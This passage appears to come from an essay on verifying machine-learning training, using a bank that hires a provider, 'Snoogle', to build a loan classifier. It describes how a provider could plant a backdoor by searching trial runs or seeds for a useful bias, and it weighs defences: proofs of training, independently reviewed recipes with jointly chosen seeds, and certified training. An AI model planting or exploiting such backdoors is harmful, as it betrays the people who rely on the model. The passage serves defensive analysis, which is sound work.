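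They consider the problem much harder when the provider contributes expertise. *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) gives the example of a seller who has supposedly collected good data and trained a good model. The bank has to judge choices that it hired Snoogle to make. A proof that Snoogle followed its own recipe gives the bank little assurance, because every model is the output of some recipe. In the extreme case, the recipe just lists all the weights, with no training involved, and the bank has to audit the model anyway.

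Experts also try many architectures and settings before the final run, and the proof covers only the run they choose to deliver. Someone planting a backdoor could search the trial runs for a useful bias, just as they could search seeds, even if the final run takes its randomness from a fair coin toss.

The bank can reduce this problem by having one provider design and publish the recipe, independent experts review it, and another provider run it with a jointly chosen seed. This helps most with a standard recipe that many people already understand. It helps less if Snoogle's expertise lies in a proprietary design, because the reviewers must be able to justify every unusual step and constant.

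### Compared with training a certifiable model

A perfect proof of training would give the bank the same assurance as running an agreed training program itself. Snoogle would have no backdoor key, whatever kind of backdoor or size of change it had planned. But it could still run ordinary attacks on the honest model and sell the adversarial examples it found, so the cleaning service would end only if the model were robust.

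Certified training addresses that problem. Adding interval bounds to the loss takes about two extra runs of the network, so it might roughly triple the compute needed for training. That overhead is similar to that of repeated training and far below that of a cryptographic proof. The loss of accuracy is a larger drawback, but the certificates exclude both natural and planted adversarial examples within their radius.

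For a small loan classifier, the bank could probably afford to train a certifiable model itself, if it has the data and the skill. It could also pay Snoogle to do the certified training and then compute the certificates itself. Either way, the bank would not need a proof of training to be protected within the certified radius, but such a proof could still rule out backdoors that use larger changes. Useful certificates are not available for a language model with a billion parameters, but Open-1B shows that repeatable training is possible at about five times the usual cost.
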